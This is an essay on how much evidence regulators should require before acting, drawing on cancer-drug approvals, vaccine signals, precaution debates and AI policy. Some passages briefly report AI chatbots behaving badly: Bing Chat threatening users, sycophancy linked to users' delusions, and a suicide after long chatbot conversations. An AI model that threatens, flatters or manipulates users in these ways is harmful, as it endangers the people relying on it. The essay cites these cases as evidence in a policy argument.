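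Whether the withdrawal of Zepzelca in September 2026 was quick or slow depends on the date it is measured from. The FDA approved the drug in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. Half a year later, a large trial of Zepzelca combined with another drug failed. Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer* explains that in 2022 the agency rejected a petition for withdrawal, because that trial had used a lower dose and patients had few alternatives.

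The next trial, LAGOON, used the approved dose. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) gives its results for 724 people. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced the results on 12 June 2026 and did not contest them. The FDA withdrew the indication on 30 September.

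That is less than four months after the announcement but more than six years after approval. The FDA's reasons in 2022 were defensible, since a failed trial at the wrong dose is poor evidence about the right one. But its decision meant four more years in which patients took a drug that nobody had shown to prolong life. Not all of them were worse off. In LAGOON, 35 per cent of people on Zepzelca alone had serious side effects from treatment, against 64 per cent on chemotherapy. Some patients might have accepted an unproven survival benefit in exchange for fewer side effects if their doctors had been able to tell them about the trade-off.

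### Does conversion prove benefit?

Whether the 61 per cent of indications that the FDA converted were successes depends on what the confirmatory trials measured. In the companion study, only 34 of the 102 trials behind conversions showed that patients lived longer. Thirty-five reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. So at most 48 of the 102 trials had shown either benefit when the FDA converted the approval.

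Many of the others relied on another surrogate, often progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A drug can therefore enter the market because it shrinks tumours and gain full approval because it delays their growth, even though no one has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Regular approvals can also rest on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in which most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates. Those drugs skipped the provisional stage, although the evidence for them was similar.

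A drug may extend life even if its trials have not shown a survival gain. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is humane but narrows the difference in survival. Some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. Others enrol people at an earlier stage of the disease, who live long enough that a difference takes years to appear. On the European benefit scale, which also covers side effects and quality of life, 46 of the 98 confirmatory trials that could be scored showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate one and 23 a low one.

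So about a third of conversions have a confirmed benefit if the test is longer survival, and about three quarters do if the test is at least an intermediate score on that scale. Either test is reasonable, but a regulator that has not chosen one before the first approval will find it hard to insist on the stricter one later, when patients are taking the drug and a company depends on the sales. A regulator would face the same choice if a chatbot company responded to reports of delusions with better scores on a test of sycophancy. The scores could justify easing a provisional restriction, but the regulator would still have to count cases to know whether fewer users were becoming psychotic.

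## How low the first threshold should be

A US judge will let workers invite others to join a lawsuit on little more than plausible allegations. The FDA wants a trial, often with a hundred or more patients, before it grants even accelerated approval. Both are low first thresholds, but the judge's is much lower. That is reasonable, because sending notice to the wrong workers does less damage than approving a useless cancer drug. Decision theory can express this reasoning as a number.

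### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product is harmful. If the regulator acts and the product is harmless, society bears a cost *C*. If the regulator does nothing and the product is harmful, society suffers a loss *L* that action would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because acting is a mistake only when the product is harmless. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

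act when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

When *L* is 9, a provisional measure that causes a loss of 1 if mistaken makes sense if the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A ban that causes a loss of 9 if mistaken makes sense only above 9/(9 + 9), or 50 per cent.

The regulator should act when the odds of harm exceed *C*/*L*, which is 1 to 9 for the provisional measure and 1 to 1 for the ban. A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so the alarm threshold in a sequential test should depend on the regulator's initial odds. If it initially thinks one product in 37 is harmful (odds of 1 to 36), a ratio of 4 is enough for the provisional measure, but the ban needs a ratio of 36.

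The example makes the provisional measure look better than it is by assuming that it prevents as much harm as the ban, which would make the ban unnecessary. Suppose instead that a warning prevents 6 of the 9 units of harm and a ban prevents all 9. Issuing a warning rather than doing nothing risks 1 unit to save 6, so the threshold is 1/7, or 14 per cent. Moving from a warning to a ban risks another 8 units to save another 3, so the threshold is 8/11, or 73 per cent. With only a ban available, the regulator would do nothing below 50 per cent. Adding a fairly effective mild measure means that it should start acting at a lower probability of harm but wait for a higher one before imposing a ban. This is an argument for having two thresholds even if no more evidence will ever arrive.

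### The value of waiting

The rule ignores the fact that more evidence usually arrives later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision-maker will learn more later and cannot undo one of the choices, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out. For example, cutting down a forest this year removes the option of waiting until next year to decide.

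Either side in a dispute over regulation can use this argument. For example, a regulator might be deciding whether to ban a product that would be in use for ten years. Each year, the product would do 0.9 units of harm if it is harmful, or 0.9 units of good if it is harmless. A study will settle the question after one year. The threshold for a ban today depends on what the regulator can reverse once the results are available.

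| What the regulator cannot undo | Cost of a mistaken ban | Loss from a mistaken release | Threshold for a ban now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| The ban | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |
| The release | 0.9 | 9 | 9% |
| Either | 9 | 9 | 50% |

A ban is permanent if the company would break up the team and abandon the product. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, makes a release permanent because the company can't recall downloaded copies. In the last row, the study is worthless because its results arrive when there is nothing left to decide.

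In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses this argument to oppose passing AI bills early. Rinehart answers the common worry that technology is outpacing the law by arguing that changing the regulatory regime for every innovation risks getting governance wrong. The argument is strongest where a rule is hard to repeal, as food irradiation illustrates. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It then approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s, and reviews since then have found irradiated food safe for consumers.

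A mild first measure can also be hard to undo if it blocks a stronger one, so it is provisional only if it can be strengthened as well as withdrawn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how tobacco companies lobbied for a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The line appeared in 1966, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state ones.

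Waiting may also make action less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work best at the start, when the authorities know least about the disease. By the time they have good evidence, it may have spread too far to contain.

Some advocates of early action go further and say that the damage from delay multiplies while the burdens of acting early only add up. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes close to this view, arguing that in complex systems, recognizing failure late often does more damage than admitting uncertainty early. Delay does much more damage if the harm compounds. A steady harm of 1 unit a month adds up to 12 units over a year. A harm that starts at the same rate and doubles every three months adds up to 65, and waiting another three months adds 69 more.

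Whether a harm compounds is an empirical question. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988, infected between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Cases of delusions linked to chatbots presumably grow with the number of users, and a product with 900 million weekly users can double only three more times before it reaches nearly everyone on earth. The losses from acting early can compound too, because later products build on earlier ones.

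### Measures that produce evidence

The table assumed that the study would produce results no matter what the regulator did. But if nobody may use the product, there may be no users to study. The regulator would then know no more at the end of a one-year hold than at the start, and would have to decide whether to renew it. If it keeps renewing, the losses from the hold equal those from a permanent ban, and the threshold rises from 9 per cent back to 50.

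A demand for chatbot logs, by contrast, protects nobody directly but may make the study possible. In the earlier example of the ten-year product, with a 20 per cent chance of harm and a reversible ban, a regulator without a study leaves the product alone and expects to lose 0.2 × 9, or 1.8 units. With a study, it expects to lose only the first year's harm, 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18 units. The logs can therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 1.62 units. If the demand itself causes a loss of 0.1 units, it would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above about 1.2 per cent, provided that the study is conclusive and the regulator acts on it.

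Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a staged policy from economic theory. They show that the textbook remedy for a harmful product, a tax equal to the harm it causes, does not achieve the best outcome when people disagree about an algorithm's risks and the regulator cannot observe what its developer expects. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox, where a limited group tries the product or hired testers attack it. After a sandbox trial, the regulator would use the results to decide between public release and withdrawal.

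A sandbox continues to produce evidence while exposing few people, but it will miss rare harms. A trial with 1,000 users would most likely find no case of psychosis made worse by a chatbot if the rate were the 0.013 per cent that Bergson and colleagues found in hospital records.

### How often early signals prove right

A regulator needs a value for *p* to use the rule, and the obvious source is the record of earlier signals. Yih, Fireman and colleagues reported ten vaccine signals, of which one was real. At that rate, a measure breaks even if it causes a loss of 1 when the signal is false and prevents a loss of 9 when the signal is real.

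A larger set comes from the FDA's database of suspected drug side effects reported by manufacturers, doctors and patients. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, examined all 603 potential signals from the database that the agency made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78 per cent) had led to action. All but three of these actions included a change to the drug's label.

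The researchers then looked for outside support for the decisions on 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70 per cent were case reports or case series, much the same kind of evidence as the original signals. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82, and 57 of those had relevant research. For 17 of the 57 (30 per cent), at least one study supported what the agency had done. The FDA's own Sentinel system had published assessments of only four, and none supported the agency's action.

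The 78 per cent measures how often the evidence persuaded the FDA, not how often the signals were right. The 30 per cent may understate the share that were right, because published studies could easily all miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000. It may also overstate that share, because one supportive study among several can arise by chance. The FDA had already screened the reports before it announced a signal, so an AI regulator should expect a lower success rate from raw complaints.

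HCPLive quotes the researchers as concluding that the FDA has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding side effects to labels. That may be the right threshold. Even if only 17 in 57 signals were real, a label change would be worthwhile as long as missing a real side effect is at least 2.4 times as bad as printing a false warning. False warnings still matter, since they can affect which drugs doctors prescribe and insurers cover. In an editorial published with the study, Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller asked for public access to the evidence behind every such decision, including decisions not to act. Without that access, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA had better evidence than the published research or acted on very little.

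In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases in which somebody claimed that a regulator had overreacted to a risk to health or the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had imposed a measure such as a ban or a label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

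| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

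Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their counts show only that critics of over-regulation have relied on many poor examples. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautionary measures, so the four false alarms among them don't give a false-alarm rate. Because 32 cases remain uncertain, between 6 and 56 per cent of the 64 cases classed as real, uncertain or false could turn out to be false alarms, assuming that regulators acted in all of them.

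The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, since scientists can seldom establish that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier report on the same 88 cases for using questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The "real" list includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, alongside ozone depletion and asbestos in schools. A regulator can also overreact to a risk that is real.

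Histories of missed harm have a selection problem, because anyone who starts from a disaster and works backwards is likely to find a warning that people ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for example, traces well-known hazards back to the first signals, in 1896 for radiation and 1898 for asbestos. To measure how often warnings come true, researchers would have to start from the warnings, including those since forgotten.

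### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

One of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms led to deaths, and in that case an adviser had proposed a staged response. In January 1976, a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met in March, one member suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal of a pandemic. By some accounts, the CDC's director and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

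President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population against swine flu. Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The programme went ahead and reached 40 million people. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The agency suspended the programme, and the swine flu did not return that winter.

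The decision was not clearly wrong under the cost-ratio rule. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If vaccinating at once rather than waiting for a clearer signal would have saved a tenth of that number, the regulator should weigh 7,000 deaths against six, and a probability of one in a thousand would have been enough to justify vaccinating at once. Hansen and Tickner also think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

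But nobody could have included those six deaths in the March calculation, because nobody knew about them. The adviser who proposed storing the vaccine had worried about this kind of surprise, because the plan was to inject some 200 million people. The regulator can't fully know *C* in advance for a measure on that scale, which is a reason to start smaller or to pause when the evidence changes. The CDC eventually paused but kept the option of resuming if the flu appeared, so it finished the year with something close to the plan it had rejected in March.

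### The precautionary principle

Many arguments for a low first threshold appeal to the precautionary principle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a mild version, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone prevention when the harm may be irreversible. The cost-ratio rule implies this whenever *L* is larger than *C*, since the threshold is then below 50 per cent. But the principle doesn't determine how far below 50 per cent the threshold should be. The paper therefore recommends weighing the severity of a harm, its plausibility and the safeguards available. Plausibility here covers both how likely the harm seems and how good the knowledge behind that judgement is.

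*More or less precaution?*, a chapter from the European Environment Agency, attributes resistance to the precautionary principle partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that one thing causes another. Such caution suits a scientific journal better than a regulator, because a journal loses little by waiting another year.

A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever promotes the technology. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, presents this version as an alternative to the reports' own approach, which treats AI as unavoidable and almost never considers slowing or refusing it. Promoters would have to show enough evidence of benefit to justify the technology's spread, as the FDA already requires for new drugs. The stronger version matters most when nobody can estimate *p*, because it keeps the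 product off the market until somebody can.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) applies a similar burden to AI systems that make claims about people, such as hiring software. The paper would count a benefit that depends on an inference only to the extent that evidence supports the inference. This limits *C* in the rule. Suppose a company says a ban would destroy 9 units of benefit but can substantiate only 3. With *L* still at 9, the threshold for the ban falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

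The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that regulation also creates risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps would forbid both acting and not acting. For example, a ban on nitrites in cured meat would have exchanged one danger for another. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which inhibits the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the compounds. Sunstein's objection is a good argument against an immediate ban, but a much weaker one against a measure like this.

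### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In AI policy, people debate the first threshold as a question of "evidence-based policy". In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties.

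Casper and colleagues quote two positions on how much evidence AI regulation should require. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new regulatory regime until we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

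The first of these roughly restates the cost-ratio rule in words. A highly committal policy has a large *C* and so needs a high *p*. That is consistent with adopting a measure with a small *C* when *p* is only 10 per cent. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in either.

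Casado is right that marginal risk is the proper measure of *L*. If a web search already gives a would-be poisoner nine tenths of the help a chatbot would, restricting chatbots can remove at most the remaining tenth. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk. But Casado's argument is weak where it demands that we understand this risk before departing from existing rules. That demand sets the same standard of evidence for a measure that only requires companies to file a form as for one that could eliminate an industry.

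Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence policymakers would be waiting for is biased towards finding no harm. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly prejudiced statements, and may miss subtler bias in the same model. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded. And lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may later appear in court.

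Their remedy distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The case for these is the same as for demanding the chatbot logs, because they impose little burden and improve every later decision.

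The burden imposed by early measures such as registration is debatable. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the costs of complying with premature or badly designed rules favour large companies over start-ups, and that such rules can hold back open-source development. Casper and colleagues would limit the burden with thresholds of cost or computing power that would exempt most small developers.

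They also consider the fear that process rules will lead to heavier ones. They say that if this happens, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is what evidence is for. That is a fair answer if policymakers read the information correctly. But reports to a compulsory incident register will increase as companies learn to use it, and policymakers may mistake that increase for a growth in harm.

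Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 authors who asked for a high standard had company ties that their article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing. This is a reason to be careful with any judgement the reader must take on trust, but the argument about committal policy does not depend on who makes it.

Newsom asked for the California report at the time of the veto, and it appeared in June 2025. It argues that simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons count as evidence, as well as observed harm. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The report also cites ExxonMobil, whose own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company told the public that the science was uncertain.

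These comparisons make prediction look easier than it is. Physicists had well-tested theories of nuclear fission and of how carbon dioxide traps heat, but no comparably strong theory predicts when an AI system will cause a catastrophe. The climate forecasts are also famous because they came true. Bommasani and colleagues say that inaction now would be extremely harmful if the people who fear extreme AI risks are right, but they do not claim to know whether those risks are real. Their claim concerns *L*, but the rule also requires *p*. Their recommendations suit this uncertainty because they emphasise transparency, outside evaluation and reports of harm.

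Work from 2026 mostly takes a similar position. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that the evidence dilemma cannot justify broad restrictions based on speculative claims alone. It recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they do not know, and revise their controls as they learn more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by urgency and possible consequences. For urgent risks whose effects would be widespread and hard to reverse, it prioritizes assessing systems before release and preparing to intervene afterwards. This fits the third row of the table on waiting, where a mistaken release is permanent. Neither specifies how probable a harm must be before a regulator restricts a product.

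### Disagreements about probabilities and about costs

In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that anyone can estimate the probability *p* of harm from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. If they are right, nobody can calculate whether a ban is worthwhile. For a cheap measure with a threshold of 1 per cent, however, a regulator only has to judge whether the probability is above 1 per cent, and people who disagree about almost everything else may agree on that.

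This reasoning fails when *L* is enormous. If the loss is a million times the cost of a measure, a probability of about one in a million is enough, and almost any frightening scenario would justify action. At such small probabilities, the regulator may not know whether its measure reduces the risk or increases it, for instance by driving development to a less careful company. If the two effects are equally likely and equally large, the measure prevents no loss on average, however large the catastrophe. Advocates of early action against extreme risks therefore have to show both that the stakes are high and that a particular measure would help.

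Costs are just as contested. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue that markets usually reward innovation too little and that overly strong regulation worsens this by reducing experimentation. If so, society loses more from a mistaken restriction than the company's revenue. The Cato Institute likewise urges lawmakers to count opportunity costs and favours permissive rules.

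Each side also says its opponents count only the effects that are easy to see. According to the European Environment Agency, the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the harm from failing to act is less tangible and comes later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the harm from premature regulation as diffuse and delayed, and so easy to neglect beside more vivid harms. Both can be right about different products. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users complained to the FTC, but nobody complains about a useful chatbot that no company built. Similarly, a suicide after a long chatbot conversation makes the news, while a slight nationwide rise in loneliness does not.

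Disagreements about the cost of a measure and about the probability of harm have different remedies. Two officials might agree that *L* is 9 and that the probability of harm is 10 per cent, but disagree about what a registration scheme would cost if it proved unnecessary. One thinks it would cost 0.1, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent, and the other thinks it would cost 2, which puts the threshold at 18 per cent. They may be able to agree on a shorter form or an exemption for small companies. If they agree that a measure would cost 1, but one puts the probability of harm at 2 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, redesigning the measure may not help, and they need evidence. Both should still support the demand for chatbot logs, which was worthwhile at any probability above 1.2 per cent.

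## How companies and claimants respond to a low first threshold

A lower threshold changes which cases reach the regulator if companies and claimants know how much evidence is required before they decide whether to submit a product or file a complaint. A test with tolerable error rates can then produce mostly wrong decisions. The cost-ratio rule doesn't account for this change because it takes the probability of harm as given, and a sequential test doesn't because it assumes that the same data will arrive wherever the regulator sets the threshold. Both assumptions are reasonable for vaccine records, since the CDC's threshold doesn't affect whether someone has a seizure.

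### When a useless product is worth submitting

Suppose that a company knows its drug does not work. A trial costs *c*, approval would bring a profit of *b*, and the regulator approves useless drugs with probability α because some trials succeed by chance. The company pays *c* whatever happens and earns *b* with probability α, so on average it makes α × *b* − *c*. Submitting the drug loses money on average when

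α < *c* / *b*

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived this limit. With a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, it is 5 per cent. If the regulator approves 4 per cent of useless drugs, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $10 million by testing it. If the regulator approves 10 per cent, the company expects to gain $50 million. The maker of an effective drug that passes 80 per cent of the time expects to gain $750 million and will submit it in either case. A strict enough threshold therefore deters companies from enrolling patients in trials of drugs they privately know are useless.

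Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which a trial costs $10 million and there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. The trial passes 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies don't submit useless drugs, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, companies submit every drug, and 56 per cent of approved drugs are useless, even though the trial's error rates are the same.

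The right threshold depends on the market as well as on the science. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, puts the limit at 14.9 per cent for an average drug and 2.7 per cent for one in the top tenth by sales. These figures are rough because Tetenov had no cost or profit data for individual drugs. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also models companies' choice of trial size. If a company can replace the $50 million trial with a $20 million one that has the same false-approval rate, the limit falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent.

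The derivation assumes that the company knows its drug is useless, cares only about average profit, and believes the regulator will keep to its announced threshold. Bates and colleagues concede that companies seldom know this much, and that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers who refuse to pay. They argue, however, that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, and that a loose threshold could make many of them worth reviving.

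Neither analysis shows that a company has knowingly tested a useless drug. Under the FDA's usual standard of two successful trials, a placebo would pass about once in 1,600 attempts, so an approved placebo would have to earn more than $80 billion to repay a $50 million investment on average. Lower standards increase the risk that companies will test useless drugs. If one success in two trials were enough, as Bates and colleagues suggest it was for Aduhelm, a company making the same investment in a placebo would roughly break even on average if approval brought in $1 billion, and would gain an average of $444 million if approval brought in $10 billion.

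A regulator may not notice that its threshold is deterring anyone. Because it sees mostly sound products, it may conclude that the test is stricter than necessary and relax it, which lets bad products in. Tetenov points out that regulators can't observe the proposals a test deters, so it is hard to know how many there are. A fall in Sixth Circuit rulings after *Clark* would be ambiguous for the same reason. Tetenov also shows that complete deterrence is not always the best aim. A regulator with a good estimate of the mix of proposals should set a somewhat lower threshold and tolerate a few slightly harmful products so that more good ones get through. The case for complete deterrence is strongest when bad proposals vastly outnumber good ones.

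### What a provisional stage adds

Now the regulator adds a provisional stage that a useless drug passes 25 per cent of the time. A drug that passes earns $400 million, after production costs, before the second stage ends. The company can expect to earn 0.25 × $400 million, or $100 million, from a $50 million trial of a useless drug. Its expected profit is $50 million, even if the second stage catches every useless drug. Making the second threshold stricter cannot remove this incentive, because the company has already earned the money.

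Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the limit to any number of stages. The regulator multiplies each payment by the highest probability that a useless product will ever trigger it, and the total must not exceed the cost of entry. In the staged test for a chatbot, alarms at likelihood ratios of 4 and 20 had false-alarm probabilities of at most 25 and 5 per cent. If a drug regulator used the same two ratios as evidence of benefit, the condition would be:

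interim profit / 4 + final profit / 20 ≤ $50 million

| Profit during the provisional stage | Amount of the $50 million it uses up | Further profit allowed after final approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1 billion |
| $100 million | $25 million | $500 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | None |
| $400 million | $100 million | Already over the limit |

Each dollar a company earns on provisional evidence counts as much against the limit as five dollars earned after final approval. Bates and colleagues reach the same figures with a "profit license", a cap on earnings that starts at the cost of the trial and grows with the evidence. If a company takes profits early, less of its license remains to grow with later evidence.

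How much a regulator can offer at each level of evidence depends on whether the company can keep interim earnings if later data go against it. Chugg and colleagues distinguish rewards paid only at the end, which can rise and fall with the evidence, from rewards that can't be clawed back. If rewards can't be clawed back, the company is in effect rewarded for its evidence at its strongest point, even if that evidence later weakens, so the regulator has to offer less at each level.

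The FDA does not cap prices or profits, but a regulator can limit how many people use a product during the provisional stage. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a sandbox that would do this, although they designed it to learn about risks. The cost of testing does little to deter AI developers from submitting bad systems. If an outside evaluation costs $1 million and access to the market is worth $1 billion, the cost deters them only if the test passes fewer than one in 1,000 bad systems. A developer that can run the same evaluation privately may also keep adjusting its system until it passes.

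### Complaints from rivals

When passing the first threshold leads to restrictions on a product, complainants often decide whether to submit evidence, and some of them may be competitors. Suppose a company can assemble a plausible dossier about a rival's chatbot for $50,000, and would gain $10 million from customers switching if the regulator restricted the chatbot. If a quarter of unfounded dossiers pass the first threshold, filing one brings in an average of $2.5 million. To make filing unprofitable, the regulator would have to cut that share to 0.5 per cent. Under Ville's inequality, this means requiring a likelihood ratio of 200, ten times what the chatbot test required for a final alarm.

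These complaints also make honest ones less informative. Suppose a regulator receives 400 dossiers, 100 of them about harmful products, and restricts every product whose dossier meets the first threshold. If 80 per cent of the dossiers about harmful products and 25 per cent of the rest meet it, the regulator restricts 155 products, of which 52 per cent are harmful. If rivals then file 1,200 more dossiers against harmless products, the regulator restricts 455, of which only 18 per cent are harmful. If a restriction is worth imposing only when the probability of harm exceeds 25 per cent, meeting the first threshold is no longer enough to justify one.

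Something like this may have happened in the drug industry. In 2017 the FTC accused the drug maker ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three lawsuits to delay generic copies of its antibiotic Vancocin. The company had questioned whether the FDA's proposed method could show that a copy was equivalent. The FDA rejected its arguments in 2012 and approved the copies. The courts dismissed the FTC's case because the conduct had ended years earlier, without deciding whether the submissions were a sham. A company with a sincere concern can make similar arguments, so a regulator cannot dismiss a complaint just because a competitor sent it.

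A filing fee would deter the wrong people. Even a small fee might put off somebody whose relative became psychotic after long conversations with a chatbot, because they have little to gain financially from a restriction, while the rival in the example would gladly pay $1 million. It would be better to make complainants declare commercial interests and to penalise those who knowingly make false claims. The threshold can also be lower for demanding chat logs than for restricting the product, because handing over logs does not send customers to a competitor, so a rival has little reason to seek such an order.

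Complainants can also search one dataset for many harms, which multiplies false alarms just as monitoring thirty vaccine-outcome pairs did. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that the standard for such searches should be stricter the less each extra hypothesis adds to the cost of the research. If each hypothesis requires its own equally expensive study, no correction is needed. Their argument is about cases such as drug approval, but it also applies to complaints. A regulator should ask how many harms a complainant looked for before finding the one in the dossier.

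### Reasons not to test

A low first threshold can also reduce the amount of evidence available by discouraging developers from testing. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a chatbot has a serious fault. A test that would find the fault costs $2 million, and the restriction that follows would cost the developer $40 million, so testing costs $14 million on average. If the developer does not test, there is a 50 per cent chance that outsiders will later discover the fault, if it exists, at a cost to the developer of $60 million. Not testing therefore costs $9 million on average, which is $5 million less than testing.

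*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms. Spending more on investigation makes the harm more likely to become public knowledge, but makes the company less likely to have a product to sell. The regulator can act only after launch. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. If it does not, it can investigate, and it may have the power to ban the product without proof.

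Figueroa and colleagues find that rules which lead the regulator to the best decisions give the company no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is not large, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so the company's research can only lead to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans these products. Research could lift the ban, but the fines needed for good decisions take the whole profit. To get companies to investigate, society has to accept some worse decisions later, for example by limiting fines or by allowing bans without proof even when the expected harm is small.

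The model covers products that companies cannot easily modify, such as asbestos. An AI developer can often retrain its system or add a safeguard, so it has more to gain from finding a fault early. The model also assumes that a company's findings become public. A company can keep a bad result to itself, so the problem may be worse than the model implies.

There is little direct evidence that regulation discourages testing. Figueroa and colleagues cite a study finding that nearly 90 per cent of AI companies conduct no research into responsible AI. They also mention that OpenAI disbanded a team working on long-term risks, which had never received the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised. Both facts fit the model, but companies may neglect such research simply because it costs money and brings in no sales.

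There is better evidence that companies withhold results. US law requires chemical companies to report findings of substantial risk to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1991 the agency offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their own files, and they handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. Companies may have failed to report some of these in good faith, because they and the agency had disagreed about what the law covered. It is not possible to tell from this episode how many studies companies chose not to run.

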